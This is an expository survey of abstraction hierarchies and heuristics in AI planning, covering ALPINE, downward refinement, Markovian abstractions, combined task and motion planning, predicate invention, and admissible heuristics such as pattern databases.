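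ALPINE turns the rules into a graph, with an arrow from one fact to a second if the second must not be placed at a higher level than the first. Facts on a cycle have to share a level, so the program merges them. It then orders the merged groups from most abstract to most detailed, following the remaining arrows. This takes little time even for large models, because the program only reads the actions and never searches for a plan.

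The Tower of Hanoi illustrates the procedure. A large, a medium and a small disk sit on the first of three pegs, and the task is to move all three to the third peg without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. Moving the large disk from peg 1 to peg 3 requires that neither of the other disks be on those pegs, so the graph has arrows from the large disk's positions to those of the medium and small disks. Moving the small disk has no preconditions about the others, so no arrows lead from its positions to theirs. Each disk's three positions form a cycle, and ALPINE produces three levels, one for each disk.

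At the top level, only the large disk exists, and the plan is a single move from peg 1 to peg 3. This move stays the same at every later level. The next level adds the medium disk, which has to move to peg 2 before the large disk moves and to peg 3 afterwards, making three moves in total. The last level inserts four moves of the small disk to complete the seven-move solution.

This result depends on how the modeller writes the actions. With one general action, "move a disk", the model no longer specifies separately which disks block which, and the basic program puts everything at a single level. Knoblock had to extend ALPINE to work out the individual cases before it could recover the three levels. In the blocks world, ALPINE finds no hierarchy, although useful ones exist for some problems.

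ALPINE also builds a new hierarchy for each problem, because a detail in one problem may be central in another. By the rules above, the robot's location and the door's state should share a level, since each can be a precondition for changing the other. But a robot about to go through a door is already in a room beside it, so opening the door requires no further travel. ALPINE can prove this and treats the door's state as a detail. If the goal requires a closed door, the proof fails, and the door's state moves up to the same level as the robot's location. The planner then immediately finds the conflict between closing the door and going through it. On the seven-room problem, the planner needed 114 nodes with ALPINE's hierarchy.

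The savings on Knoblock's two showcase problems were much larger:

| Problem | Nodes without abstraction | Nodes with ALPINE | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving three boxes between rooms with locked doors | 4,069 | 194 | 76 steps, then 45 |
| Machining two parts in a workshop | 5,150 | 39 | unchanged |

These results are for single problems, and the average differences are smaller. Knoblock ran 250 random problems in each of the two domains. Across all the solvable problems, the difference in planning time was not statistically significant, because building and using a hierarchy takes more time than it saves on easy problems. The difference was significant for robot problems that needed at least 40 steps and workshop problems that needed at least 10. The Tower of Hanoi saving comes from mathematical analysis, not these experiments.

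Ordered monotonicity also doesn't ensure that a refinement exists. If a door in the robot problem can't be unlocked, the abstract plan fails and the planner has to backtrack to the abstract level, even though nothing in the refinement changed an abstract fact.

### When abstract plans rarely survive

*Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, by Bacchus and Yang, examines how much this backtracking slows planning. Bacchus and Yang had noticed in experiments that hierarchies helped only if most abstract plans could be refined, and that they sometimes made planning slower. They replaced the assumption that refinement always succeeds with a probability *p* that a given abstract plan can be refined to the next level, but kept the assumptions that gaps are small and independent.

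In their model, each abstract plan has *B* possible refinements, so the search moves through a tree of plans. On average, a plan that can be refined has *pB* refinements that can be refined further. If *pB* is less than 1, bad branches fail quickly. If it is greater than 1, a bad branch can keep producing promising plans for several levels before it fails. In this range, the work of the search grows by a factor of roughly (pB)ⁿ, although it falls again as *p* approaches 1 and bad branches become rare.

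The 16-step example shows the pattern. With ten possible refinements per plan, their formulas give the following approximate costs:

| Probability that a plan can be refined | Expected search cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 135 |
| 0.9 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 2,600 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 |

Even the worst of these is far below 43 million. But the example assumes that every gap takes two steps and that gaps don't interfere with each other, and the advantage shrinks quickly if either assumption fails. Surprisingly little search seems to be needed when *p* is very low, but Bacchus and Yang found that this has little practical use. *B* is usually large, so *p* would have to be tiny for bad branches to die out.

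They also let the probability of refinement vary between levels. For a given set of probabilities, a hierarchy usually does better if refinement becomes more likely towards the detailed levels, because the planner then encounters failures early. This supports Sacerdoti's idea of dealing first with conditions that have no short plan. Their program, HIGHPOINT, takes ALPINE's hierarchy, estimates the probabilities from sample problems, and merges or reorders levels accordingly. In their tests, it outperformed ALPINE.

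### When every refinement succeeds and the plan is still bad

In *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, Bäckström and Jonsson (1995) challenged the assumption that the finished plan is close to the shortest one. They constructed a family of problems in which the hierarchy is ordered monotonic and has the downward refinement property, so every abstract plan can be refined, but the finished plan may still be exponentially longer than the shortest one.

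Their construction works like pairs of switches stacked on top of each other, all off at the start. The planner can flip the switches in the bottom pair freely. In every higher pair, it can flip the left switch only while both switches in the pair below are on, and the right switch only while both are off. The goal is to turn on both switches in the top pair.

With two pairs, the best plan has four steps. It turns on the top right switch while the bottom pair is still off, then the two bottom switches, then the top left switch. A planner finds this plan if its hierarchy puts the top right switch at the highest level. If the hierarchy puts the top left switch there instead, the planner commits to turning that one on first. It then needs six steps, because it has to turn the bottom pair on, turn on the top left switch, and turn the bottom pair off again before it can turn on the top right switch.

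Each extra pair of switches makes the difference larger. Let L(n) be the length of the plan for *n* switches. With the good hierarchy, L(n) = 2 + L(n − 2), which gives *n* steps. With the bad one, the planner has to work through everything below twice, so L(n) = 2 + 2L(n − 2), which gives 2^(n/2 + 1) − 2 steps. For 40 switches, the plan has 40 steps with the good hierarchy and 2,097,150 with the bad one.

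Both hierarchies respect all the arrows in ALPINE's graph, so the basic program chooses between them arbitrarily. HIGHPOINT doesn't help either, because every refinement succeeds and all its estimated probabilities are 1. The full version of ALPINE merges neighbouring levels that contain no part of the goal, which would avoid the problem here, but Bäckström and Jonsson note that including the other switches in the goal prevents this merging. They also proved that choosing the best of the orders ALPINE allows is NP-hard, and so is getting within any constant factor of the shortest plan. No efficient method exists for either task unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

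An ordinary planner with a simple standard heuristic solves the switch problems in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from the hierarchy alone. The problems are artificial, but Bäckström and Jonsson argue that they are no less realistic than the Tower of Hanoi. That puzzle is the standard example of exponential savings, and its shortest solutions are themselves exponentially long. Bäckström and Jonsson don't recommend giving up on hierarchies, and their result doesn't show how often real problems have this structure.

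In *Friends or Foes?*, Hoffmann and Sabharwal doubt the approach for a different reason. They argue that searching a simplified version of a problem probably won't help planning as it has helped model checking, the automatic search for errors in hardware and software, which relies heavily on this technique. The main reason they give is that model checkers traditionally search blindly, whereas planners already have heuristics to guide them. A planner can also derive such a heuristic from an abstraction, and then it doesn't need to refine the abstraction's plans.

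### Adding detail only where safety requires it

An ABSTRIPS plan is unusable until the planner has restored every precondition. In *Dynamic Abstraction Planning*, Goldman, Musliner and colleagues (1997) developed a method whose abstract plans a machine can execute as they are. They built it for CIRCA, a control system for machines that must react before a deadline. In their main example, a robot arm packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. If an emergency light comes on, the arm has to push a button within 30 seconds.

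A plan in CIRCA assigns an action, or no action, to every state the system can reach, and is safe only if the system can never reach a failure state. The original planner listed these states in full detail. Dynamic abstraction planning instead starts with very coarse states and splits one only when it needs more information.

Suppose the planner begins with two states, light off and light on. When the light is on, the arm must push the button, which it can do only with an empty gripper. The state description doesn't include the gripper, so the planner splits "light on" into "light on, gripper empty" and "light on, gripper full". It assigns the button push to the state with the empty gripper, and then has to find another action for the state with the full gripper or make that state unreachable. It doesn't split "light off", since nothing there depends on the gripper yet. The planner can therefore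 no longer predict which "light on" state will follow when the light comes on, so the plan has to cover both.

The safety guarantee comes from treating actions and dangerous events differently. The planner may assign an action to an abstract state only if the action's preconditions hold in every concrete state it represents, but must guard against any event that could happen in even one of them. ABSTRIPS treats a missing condition as satisfied, which is why the robot walks through closed doors. This planner instead rules out actions that need the missing condition and assumes that events that need it can happen. Leaving out a variable can therefore make the planner too cautious until it splits the state, but it can't make an unsafe plan look safe.

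On the largest robot-arm problem, the number of states fell from 826 to 89 and the planning time from 222 seconds to 1.13. The original planner assigned the button push to 54 separate states, which the new plan covered with three abstract ones. The method saved nothing on a small test problem with a single feature, because there was nothing to leave out. These comparisons are approximate because the prototype didn't yet work out all the timing requirements, which matter because the button has to be pushed in time. The guarantee also covers only the features and events that the user has described, so if the user doesn't mention that the button can jam, splitting states won't add that possibility.

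Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2017) give a more general guarantee in the situation calculus, McCarthy's logical language for describing actions and their results. They connect an abstract theory to a detailed one by translating each abstract fact into a detailed condition and each abstract action into a small program of detailed actions. The abstract theory is *sound* if every situation that the detailed theory allows has a match in the abstract one. If the abstract theory then implies that a plan reaches its goal, some way of carrying out the plan in detail reaches it too. The abstract theory is *complete* if every situation it allows also has a match in the detailed theory. It then implies everything that the detailed theory implies about the abstract facts and actions.

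The robot's abstract action "change rooms" could stand for the program "open the door if it is closed, then go through". If every door is unlocked, this abstraction is sound, and the planner can ignore doors until it is time to move. The abstraction is unsound if a door may be locked with its key on the far side, because the program cannot succeed in some of the allowed situations. To repair it, the modeller has to give "change rooms" the precondition that the robot can get the door open. This puts one fact about the lock back into the abstract theory, which can still leave out whether the door is open or closed.

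## How blocks world leaves geometry out of picking up a block

ABSTRIPS can restore the preconditions it ignores because its user has written them all down. In blocks world, the pickup action lacks preconditions that nobody wrote down in the first place. Leaving aside the bookkeeping about which block stood on what, the usual version looks like this:

```
(:action pickup
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (gripper-empty) (nothing-on ?b))
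  :effect (and (in-gripper ?b) (not (gripper-empty))))
```

A real arm also has to reach the block without hitting anything. In their 2016 paper on how abstraction can make a solvable problem unsolvable, Srivastava and colleagues point out that whether it can do so depends on where the robot's base stands, where the block lies, the shapes of the robot and the block, the grip and the path of the arm. A neighbouring block can be in the way even if nothing is stacked. A plan that is correct in blocks world may therefore be spurious and fail at its first step.

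They also note that the usual model would be right for a robot that was infinitely tall, or hung from an infinitely high ceiling, and lifted blocks by suction or with a magnet. In this sense, they suggest, planning research may never have addressed the true blocks-world problem. That criticism is harsh, since blocks world mostly serves to test search methods, but it is fair if a robot has to carry out the plan.

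### When the result depends on what came before

Srivastava and colleagues examine what an omission does to a model by starting with a small domain description that they assume is perfectly accurate, then dropping one fact from it. In a simplified version of their example, a block is at location 1 or location 2, and the gripper either holds it or doesn't. As in their model, the block's recorded location changes only when the robot places it. "Place at 2" moves the block to location 2 if the gripper is holding it, and otherwise does nothing.

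| Start | After "pick up" | After "pick up" and "place at 2" |
|---|---|---|
| at 1, not in gripper | at 1, in gripper | at 2, not in gripper |
| at 1, in gripper | at 1, in gripper | at 2, not in gripper |

Now the modeller drops the fact "in gripper". Both starting states become the single abstract state "at 1", and picking up the block no longer changes anything the model records. "Place at 2" moves the block if "pick up" came before it but may leave the block in place otherwise, so the best available description of the action is "the block moves to 2 or stays at 1".

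The model has lost the Markov property, which requires that the current state and action be enough to determine the possible next states and their probabilities, so that earlier history adds nothing. For an abstraction *f*, let [a]_f(s) be the set of abstract states that action *a* can lead to from the concrete states behind *s*:

[a]_f(s) = { f(a(x)) : x ∈ f⁻¹(s) }.

Srivastava and colleagues call the abstraction *Markovian* if, for every sequence of actions and every abstract state *s*,

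[a₁ a₂ … a_k]_f(s) = [a₁]_f [a₂]_f … [a_k]_f(s),

where the rightmost action comes first. The left side runs the whole sequence in the concrete model and abstracts the result once. The right side abstracts after every step, as a planner working in the abstract model has to. For "pick up" followed by "place at 2", the left side is {at 2} and the right side is {at 1, at 2}.

The result depends on whether the planner can choose between the two outcomes. On the usual reading it can't, and a plan counts only if it works whichever outcome occurs. No action is then guaranteed to move the block, so a problem with a two-step solution looks unsolvable. If the planner could choose, it would return the plan "place at 2", which does nothing when the gripper is empty.

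Their main positive result is that this can't happen if an abstraction keeps every predicate that appears in the precondition of any action, including conditions attached to single effects. Such an abstraction is Markovian. Each condition the action tests is either true in all the concrete states behind an abstract state or false in all of them, so the action adds and deletes the same facts in each. The abstract action therefore has one result, and every concrete state behind *s* leads to it. It follows that every sequence of abstract states has a concrete sequence behind it, so the right side of the equation contains nothing that is missing from the left. The reverse inclusion always holds, because abstracting at each step can add outcomes but never remove any.

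The coffee model without the mail variables meets this condition. Dropping "in gripper" violates it.

Keeping every tested predicate is sufficient to make an abstraction Markovian, but not necessary. Srivastava and colleagues prove that an abstraction fails to be Markovian exactly when some sequence of actions can lead into a set of concrete states that can't produce an outcome the abstract model predicts for them. In the example, "at 1, in gripper" is such a state, because the model allows the block to stay at 1 after "place at 2", but from that state it never does. "Pick up" always leads to such a state.

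For a real arm, the theorem mostly explains the difficulty. One precondition of picking up a block is that nothing is in the way, so a modeller who wants the theorem's guarantee has to keep the geometry that the abstraction was supposed to remove.

### Outcomes the robot can choose and effects left open

Srivastava and colleagues propose adding two features to planning languages so that a model can be imprecise but still correct. The first is *angelic nondeterminism*, which they take from earlier work on hierarchical planning. An angelic action has several possible outcomes, and the agent chooses which one occurs.

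Their full example needs this because the robot can approach a location from the left or the right, and the gripper ends up on the side it came from. Suppose the abstraction drops the predicate that links the chosen direction to the final position. If nature chooses the outcome, no plan can guarantee that the gripper finishes on the left. But the robot picks the direction, so the goal is easy to achieve. Marking the two outcomes as angelic keeps the problem solvable.

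Many omissions mix the two kinds of choice. The general rule is that the agent first chooses the action's arguments σ, and nature then chooses among the concrete states *x* that the abstraction has merged:

Angelic over σ { Nature over x { the effect of the action with arguments σ in state x } }.

If no action ever changes the dropped predicate, as with the approach direction, the agent's choices alone determine the outcome. The agent can't determine it in the first example, because no choice of arguments for "place" puts a block into an empty gripper. In that case the modeller has to keep the predicate or merge "pick up" and "place" into one action with a single certain result, much as Amarel merged loading, crossing and unloading.

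The second addition is for effects that are certain but take a lot of computation to work out. Putting a block down may obstruct the gripper's access to other blocks. Which blocks it obstructs depends on its shape, orientation and position, and computing this in advance for every possible placement is impractical. Treating these effects as nondeterministic would be wrong again, because two blocks could then always end up obstructing each other, and no plan would be safe. Srivastava and colleagues attach the note +{obstructs} to the action, which means that the action may add some obstruction facts but the abstract model doesn't determine which. The action's other effects remain guaranteed, and a separate geometric program can work out the obstructions once the planner has chosen a placement.

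A planner for such models has to work in a loop. It finds an abstract plan, has a lower-level program check it, and, if the check fails, receives a new fact that rules the plan out. The 2016 paper contains no experiments. Its evidence that the loop works comes from existing robot systems, including one that two of its three authors had helped build.

### An arm reaching into clutter

Roboticists call the problem combined task and motion planning. A task planner chooses the actions and their order, and a motion planner searches for a collision-free path for the arm. Running one after the other often fails, because the task planner may choose an action for which no such path exists.

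A complete list of obstructions, computed beforehand for the task planner, would be very long. *Combined Task and Motion Planning Through an Extensible Planner-Independent Interface Layer* (Srivastava, Fang and colleagues, 2014) estimates that a flat world with five objects, ten sample points along each axis and paths that follow the grid needs close to 50,000 obstruction facts for the initial state alone. The estimate rises to about 10¹¹ for a similarly crude grid covering the base and one arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot.

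Their alternative gives the task planner names in place of numbers. A name such as "a grasping pose for block 1" stands for coordinates that nobody has computed yet. With shortened names, the pick action becomes:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?b ?from ?to ?path)
  :precondition (and (gripper-empty) (gripper-at ?from)
                     (grasping-pose ?to ?b)
                     (motion-plan ?path ?from ?to)
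                     (forall (?c) (not (obstructs ?c ?path ?b))))
  :effect (and (in-gripper ?b) (not (gripper-empty))
               (not (gripper-at ?from)) (gripper-at ?to)))
```

A program called the interface layer connects this model to the geometry. For example, the gripper may have to move block 1 to a marked region while block 2 is in the way.

1. The initial state lists no obstructions, so the task planner treats the path as clear. It plans to pick up block 1 and place it in the region.
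2. The interface layer replaces the names with sampled poses and asks the motion planner for a path to each. It backtracks through the combinations, and all of them fail.
3. It returns to one of the failed attempts and identifies the objects in the arm's way. It then adds the fact that block 2 obstructs the path to block 1.
4. The task planner plans again from the updated state. The new plan moves block 2 first, and this time the interface layer finds a path for every step.

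The closed-world assumption is only a first guess here, and the motion planner's failures are used to correct it. If the robot can't move the obstacle, as with the table, the updated problem has no solution and the interface layer tries another of the failed attempts. After a set number of these, it discards the facts it has collected and starts again with new random poses.

Srivastava, Fang and colleagues prove that the method finds a solution whenever the sampled poses allow one, provided that the motion planner always stops, the robot can't reach a dead end (a state from which the goal is unreachable) and actions can remove obstructions but never create them. Under these conditions, each failure adds a fact that only an action can remove, and there are finitely many such facts. A crowded table breaks the last condition because any object the robot puts down may block another. The evidence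 for that case has to come from experiments, which were run in a simulator with a limit of 600 seconds per problem.

| Task | Solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Take an object from a drawer, moving the obstacle in front optional | 100% | 34 s |
| The same, moving the obstacle necessary | 100% | 185 s |
| Pick one object from a table with 15 objects | 100% | 32 s |
| 20 objects | 94% | 57 s |
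| 25 objects | 90% | 69 s |
| 30 objects | 84% | 77 s |
| 35 objects | 67% | 71 s |
| 40 objects | 63% | 68 s |
| Lay a dinner table with 2 items | 100% | 63 s |
| 4 items | 100% | 133 s |
| 6 items | 100% | 209 s |

Each figure for the crowded table comes from 100 random problems, and each of the others from ten. The crowded table had no free area for setting things aside, and the robot could grasp only from the side. The average time hardly changes between 25 and 40 objects, presumably because it leaves out the problems that reached the ten-minute limit. Those failures are hard to interpret because a motion planner that works by sampling can't prove that no path exists. A problem unsolved at the limit may have no solution or may only have needed more samples.

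The dinner task, which the team also ran on a real PR2, exposed a milder omission. The robot correctly carried the cups and bowls on a tray, but it often reached across its body because the task model did not distinguish a convenient hand from an awkward one. The plans succeeded but wasted effort. The team added a penalty for using the wrong hand and an action for passing an object from one hand to the other. These changes improved the robot's behaviour but made the planning problem harder.

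The interface layer can discover which objects obstruct which paths only because someone wrote a predicate for obstruction and a program that tests it. It can handle stacking or weight limits in the same way, but only if someone writes a predicate and a test for each. Without a predicate for wetness, it cannot report that a block slipped out of the gripper because it was wet.

### Learning predicates from demonstrations

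Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022), in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, had a program find the missing predicates. It starts with an exact simulator, between 50 and 200 demonstrations of solved tasks, and the predicates needed to state goals, such as "block 1 is on block 2". A simple grammar generates 200 candidate predicates by comparing one feature of an object with a threshold, negating the result or applying it to all objects. The program repeatedly adds the candidate that most reduces the estimated planning time, until none reduces it further.

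Estimating planning time requires a guess at whether the robot could carry out an abstract plan. Silver and colleagues base it on the length of the demonstration alone. If the abstract plan has length *m* and the demonstration length *n*, they set the probability of success to

(1 − ε) × ε^|m − n|, with ε = 0.00001.

An abstract plan that is much shorter than a good demonstration is suspicious, because the demonstrator would probably have used it if it worked. A much longer plan is also a bad sign, because the planner would take a long time to find it.

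One of their examples initially leaves out the same fact that Srivastava and colleagues dropped. The goal is a tower with b1 on b2 and b2 on b3, and b4 sits on b2. The predicate names below are human interpretations of what the program found, and the probabilities are calculated from the formula, assuming the demonstration takes six actions.

| Predicate just added | Abstract plan | What goes wrong | Estimated probability |
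|---|---|---|---|
| None | stack b2 on b3, stack b1 on b2 | the gripper is empty | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Holding | pick up b2, stack it, pick up b1, stack it | b4 is on b2 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Nothing above | pick up b4, pick up b2, stack it, pick up b1, stack it | the gripper already holds b4 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hand empty | pick up b4, put it down, then as in the second row | nothing | nearly 1 |

Silver and colleagues tested the method on new tasks with more objects and harder goals than in the demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within ten seconds. The planner normally tries other abstract plans when it can't carry out the first. The third column gives the results when it can try only the first.

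| Simulated environment | Learned predicates | Learned, first abstract plan only | Designed by hand | Goal predicates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing blocks along a line | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 39.6 |
| Building towers | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 3.2 |
| Washing, drying, painting and storing parts | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 0.0 |
| Assembly with tools | 96.8 | 42.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The learned predicates are about as good as those designed by hand, and in the first environment they made planning about seven times faster. The program had invented a predicate for a block that is not yet on any target, which stops the planner from moving blocks already in place.

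The tool environment is the most relevant to blocks world because it has physical constraints that the grammar can't express, so the learned model is still incomplete after training. It reaches 96.8% only because the planner moves on when a plan turns out to be impossible. Without that, the figure falls by more than half. Silver and colleagues designed for this by not requiring the downward refinement property, on the grounds that learned abstractions usually lose critical geometric information.

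They also tried a more common way of choosing predicates, which stops once the abstract model correctly predicts every step of the demonstrations. It consistently chose good predicates but too few of them. In the tower environment, it stopped at "holding", although planning also requires predicates for whether a block is covered and whether the hand is full. This is probably because the demonstrations contain no failures. Nobody in them tries to pick up a covered block, so a model without that precondition still predicts every step correctly.

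The results depend on two favourable conditions. The simulator is exact, and the demonstrations came from a planner that used the hand-designed predicates, so the missing distinctions had already shaped the training data. The method also can't find a predicate outside its grammar. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) addresses this last limit with IVNTR, a system that keeps the two-level planner but trains neural networks to serve as the predicates instead of choosing them from a list of candidates. The paper argues that earlier methods took their candidates from a grammar or a large pretrained model because planning speed gives a neural network no smooth signal to learn from, and that such candidates restrict these methods in complicated, high-dimensional settings.

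### Planning with noisy predicates

A robot can also cope with a poor abstraction by learning better actions. *SLAP* (Shortcut Learning for Abstract Planning; Liu, Li and Eysenbach, 2025) takes the predicates and a set of basic skills as given. It looks for pairs of abstract states that no single skill connects and uses reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards, to train a movement from one to the other. The planner then treats each successful movement as another action.

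In one task, a robot arm has to place a block where a tower of other blocks stands. The ordinary planner unstacks the tower one block at a time, because each of its skills moves one object. SLAP picks up the target block and then knocks the tower aside, which cuts the average plan from 245.8 time steps to 79.2. In a crowded drawer, SLAP wiggles the robot's open fingers around the target to make room, which cuts the average from 352.1 steps to 165.8. Both methods solved every task in this comparison.

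Liu and colleagues then made the drawer's predicates unreliable. Normally, an object counts as blocking the target if it is closer than *w*, the width of one object. In the test, the program drew a new random threshold at every step, and both methods replanned each time.

| Range of the threshold | SLAP | Planner without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly *w* | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75*w* to *w* | 100% | 100% |
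| 0.5*w* to *w* | 92% | 54% |
| *w* to 2*w* | 0% | 63% |

If the threshold is too low, the predicates miss real obstacles, as blocks world does. The ordinary planner then chooses grasps that can't work. SLAP does better because some of its learned movements start from these misclassified states and still clear a path to the target.

With thresholds up to 2*w*, the predicates indicate obstacles that aren't there. SLAP rarely pushes an object as far as 2*w* from the target, so whether the target counts as blocked depends almost entirely on the latest random draw. The map of abstract states is then no longer a useful guide to which movements to learn. This range is also twice as wide as the one above it, so the result doesn't establish that imaginary obstacles are worse than missing ones. With thresholds between *w* and 1.5*w*, SLAP's plans were still 45% shorter than the ordinary planner's.

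Another test removed the tower's top block from the simulator that the planner used but left it in the world. The ordinary planner kept trying to grasp the second block, collided with the hidden one and succeeded in 2% of trials. SLAP succeeded in 78%, because a sweep of the arm knocks over the hidden block along with the rest. SLAP did not detect the hidden block, which is acceptable when an obstacle can be shoved aside but could lead to damage when the unseen object is fragile.

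### Noticing that a distinction is missing

These systems get evidence of an omission at different times. Silver's program gets it during training, when an abstract plan is shorter than a good demonstration. On a new task, it has no demonstration to compare with, and its set of predicates no longer changes. If a plan fails, the planner tries the next one without identifying the cause. The interface layer does identify the cause while solving a task, but only in terms of predicates that someone supplied.

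*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a Brown University dissertation, describes robot skills called PACTS that detect problems during execution. They generate a movement together with a prediction of which predicates will become true along the way. In one demonstration, a simulated robot opens a door and starts to align a T-shaped block, but an adversary closes the door. The updated predicates contradict the plan, so the system replans, reopens the door and finishes the job. It can do this because "the door is open" is already one of its predicates. A person defines the predicates and actions by hand, and Quartey lists discovering either automatically as an open problem.

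He treats recognising that an abstraction is insufficient as a separate open problem and sketches how a robot might approach it. If the robot repeatedly failed to find a grasp, it could inspect the nearby geometry. If an action had an unexpected effect, the action model might be missing a property. The robot could use a pretrained model to guess what that property is, then take measurements to test the guess. It would also have to distinguish "I have not seen an obstacle" from "there is no obstacle", which the closed-world assumption treats as the same.

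Quartey has not built this system, and he notes that testing one would require tasks with relevant objects or conditions deliberately left out. The hidden block in SLAP's tower is such a test, but it measured only whether the robot finished the task. A robot that recognised the problem would also have to report that something unseen was in the way.

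## Simplified models used as heuristics for a truck with limited fuel

A robot whose model lacks a hidden block may attempt a plan that the block makes impossible. Many planners leave variables out with less risk, because they search in the full model and use a simpler one only to estimate how far each state is from the goal.

Suppose towns A, B and C lie along a road in that order, and a truck at A has to reach C. Driving to a neighbouring town burns one unit of fuel. The tank holds one unit and is full at the start. The state has two variables, location and fuel, so (A, 1) means the truck is at A with one unit. There are six states. The start is a dead end because the truck runs out of fuel at B and can't reach C.

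### Ignoring what actions make false

The delete relaxation is a simplified model that empties each action's list of deleted facts, so actions never make a fact false. Their preconditions and the facts they add stay the same.

| | Full model | Delete relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | at A, fuel 1 | at A, fuel 1 |
| After driving to B | at B, fuel 0 | at A, at B, fuel 1, fuel 0 |
| After driving to C | impossible | at A, at B, at C, fuel 1, fuel 0 |

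After the first leg, the relaxed truck is in two towns at once and its tank is both full and empty. The fact "fuel 1" is still true, so the second leg is possible and the heuristic estimates two steps to the goal, although no plan exists. If the planner computes the estimate again at (B, 0), it correctly finds that even the relaxed problem has no plan, because no action adds "fuel 1".

The relaxation is popular because it takes little computation. Hoffmann, Sabharwal and Domshlak note that a planner can solve the relaxed problem in time proportional to its size. How much the relaxation distorts the estimate depends on the problem. In the Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks, the relaxed plan has *n* moves, while the real one has about 2ⁿ. In delivery problems, vehicles in the relaxed problem never have to drive back. Ignoring the facts that loading and unloading delete does not shorten the plan,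 however, because an optimal plan never has to undo these actions.

### Admissible and safe heuristics

Let h*(s) be the cost of the cheapest plan from state *s* in the full model, or ∞ if *s* is a dead end. A heuristic *h* is *admissible* if it never overestimates:

h(s) ≤ h*(s) for every state *s*.

A heuristic h is *safe* if h(s) = ∞ only when h*(s) = ∞. A safe heuristic may fail to detect a dead end, but it never labels a solvable state as one. Every admissible heuristic is safe, because an infinite estimate for a solvable state would be an overestimate. Not every safe heuristic is admissible, since doubling an admissible estimate keeps it safe but may raise it above h*(s).

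The cost of an optimal relaxed plan is an admissible estimate, since any real plan still works when actions delete nothing. Finding an optimal relaxed plan is NP-hard, so many planners use whichever relaxed plan they find quickly. That estimate is safe, meaning it never marks a solvable state as a dead end, but it can exceed the true cost.

All of this assumes that no precondition requires a fact to be false. Suppose the truck can drive only if its handbrake is not on, and releasing the brake deletes the fact "brake on". In the relaxation, the brake stays on forever, so the heuristic reports a dead end even though the truck only needs its brake released. Bäckström and Jonsson mention this exception in *Bridging the Gap Between Refinement and Heuristics in Abstraction* (2013). The usual fix is to add the opposite fact, "brake off", which becomes true when the brake is released.

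### Why A* still finds the best plan

A*, the search from Rob's coffee errand, keeps a list of the states it has reached and expands the one with the lowest sum

f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where g(s) is the cost of the cheapest path it has found to *s*. It stops when the state it picks is a goal.

To give the truck a solvable problem, suppose that A has a fuel pump and the tank holds two units. Refuelling adds one unit, and every action costs 1. The best plan is to refuel and then drive twice, for a cost of 3. Suppose also that the heuristic leaves out fuel altogether and counts only the remaining drives. A* then picks these states:

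| State | Cost so far | Estimate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (B, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (A, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (B, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (C, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The heuristic ignores fuel, so (B, 0) looks promising. A* expands that state, checks the next drive against the full model, and rejects it because the tank is empty. The search makes one useless expansion but still returns the best plan.

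The same argument works for any admissible heuristic. Let C* be the cost of the best plan. Until A* finishes, its list always contains some state *s* that lies on a best plan and that A* has reached as cheaply as possible. For this state,

f(s) = g(s) + h(s) ≤ g(s) + h*(s) = C*.

If A* has also reached a goal by a suboptimal route, that goal's sum is greater than C*, so A* expands *s* first and can't stop with the worse plan.

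Without the pump, A* expands (A, 1) and (B, 0), runs out of states and correctly reports that there is no plan. But the extra search can be much larger. Suppose the truck, still without a pump, has to take ten packages from A to C. While it is at A, each package is either in the town or on the truck, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Once it is at B, each package can be at A, at B or on the truck, which adds 3¹⁰ = 59,049. If the heuristic omits fuel, all 60,073 states have finite estimates, and A* has to expand all of them before reporting failure. The delete relaxation rules out the states at B, so A* expands only the 1,024 at A. A heuristic that accounted fully for fuel would reject the initial state immediately.

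### When pruning loses the plan

The guarantee no longer holds if the planner uses the simplified model to discard actions. FF, a planner that Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel published in 2001, discards actions this way in its first attempt at a problem. It computes a relaxed plan for the current state and considers only the *helpful actions*, those that add a fact the relaxed plan needs right after its first step.

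For the truck with a pump, the relaxed plan is to drive twice. The only helpful action is the drive to B. Refuelling is not helpful because "fuel 1" is already true and the relaxed drive doesn't use it up. FF's first search therefore drives to B and gets stuck. FF then restarts with a slower search that considers all actions, and finds the plan. A planner without this fallback would wrongly report that the problem has no solution.

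An unsafe heuristic can cause the same error, because planners normally discard any state with an infinite estimate. In the handbrake example, the planner would stop at the initial state. A finite overestimate is less serious because A* will still find a plan, though it may not be optimal.

### Pattern databases and spurious states

The heuristic that counts only drives comes from a *projection*, an abstraction that keeps some of the state variables, called the *pattern*, and ignores the rest. A *pattern database* is a table of the exact distance to the goal from every state in the projection. The planner fills the table once by searching backwards from the goal, then looks up each state it meets during the main search.

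For the original truck, with one unit of fuel and no pump, there are three possible tables:

| Pattern | Entries | Estimate for the start |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 2 | 0 |
| Location | 3 | 2 |
| Location and fuel | 6 | ∞ |

All three are admissible, because every real path has a counterpart in the projection that costs no more. Only the last one reveals the dead end, and it is as large as the full model.

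Projections can also add states that the planner could never reach in the full model. When the model is projected onto location, the truck can get from A to C, although in the full model it can't reach any state at C from (A, 1). Zilles and Holte (2010) call such abstract states *spurious* in *The computational complexity of avoiding spurious states in state space abstraction*. An abstract state is spurious relative to a chosen concrete state if the planner can reach it from the chosen state's abstract image, but can't reach any corresponding concrete state from the chosen state in the original problem. For a pattern database, which starts from the goal, the same definition applies with every action reversed.

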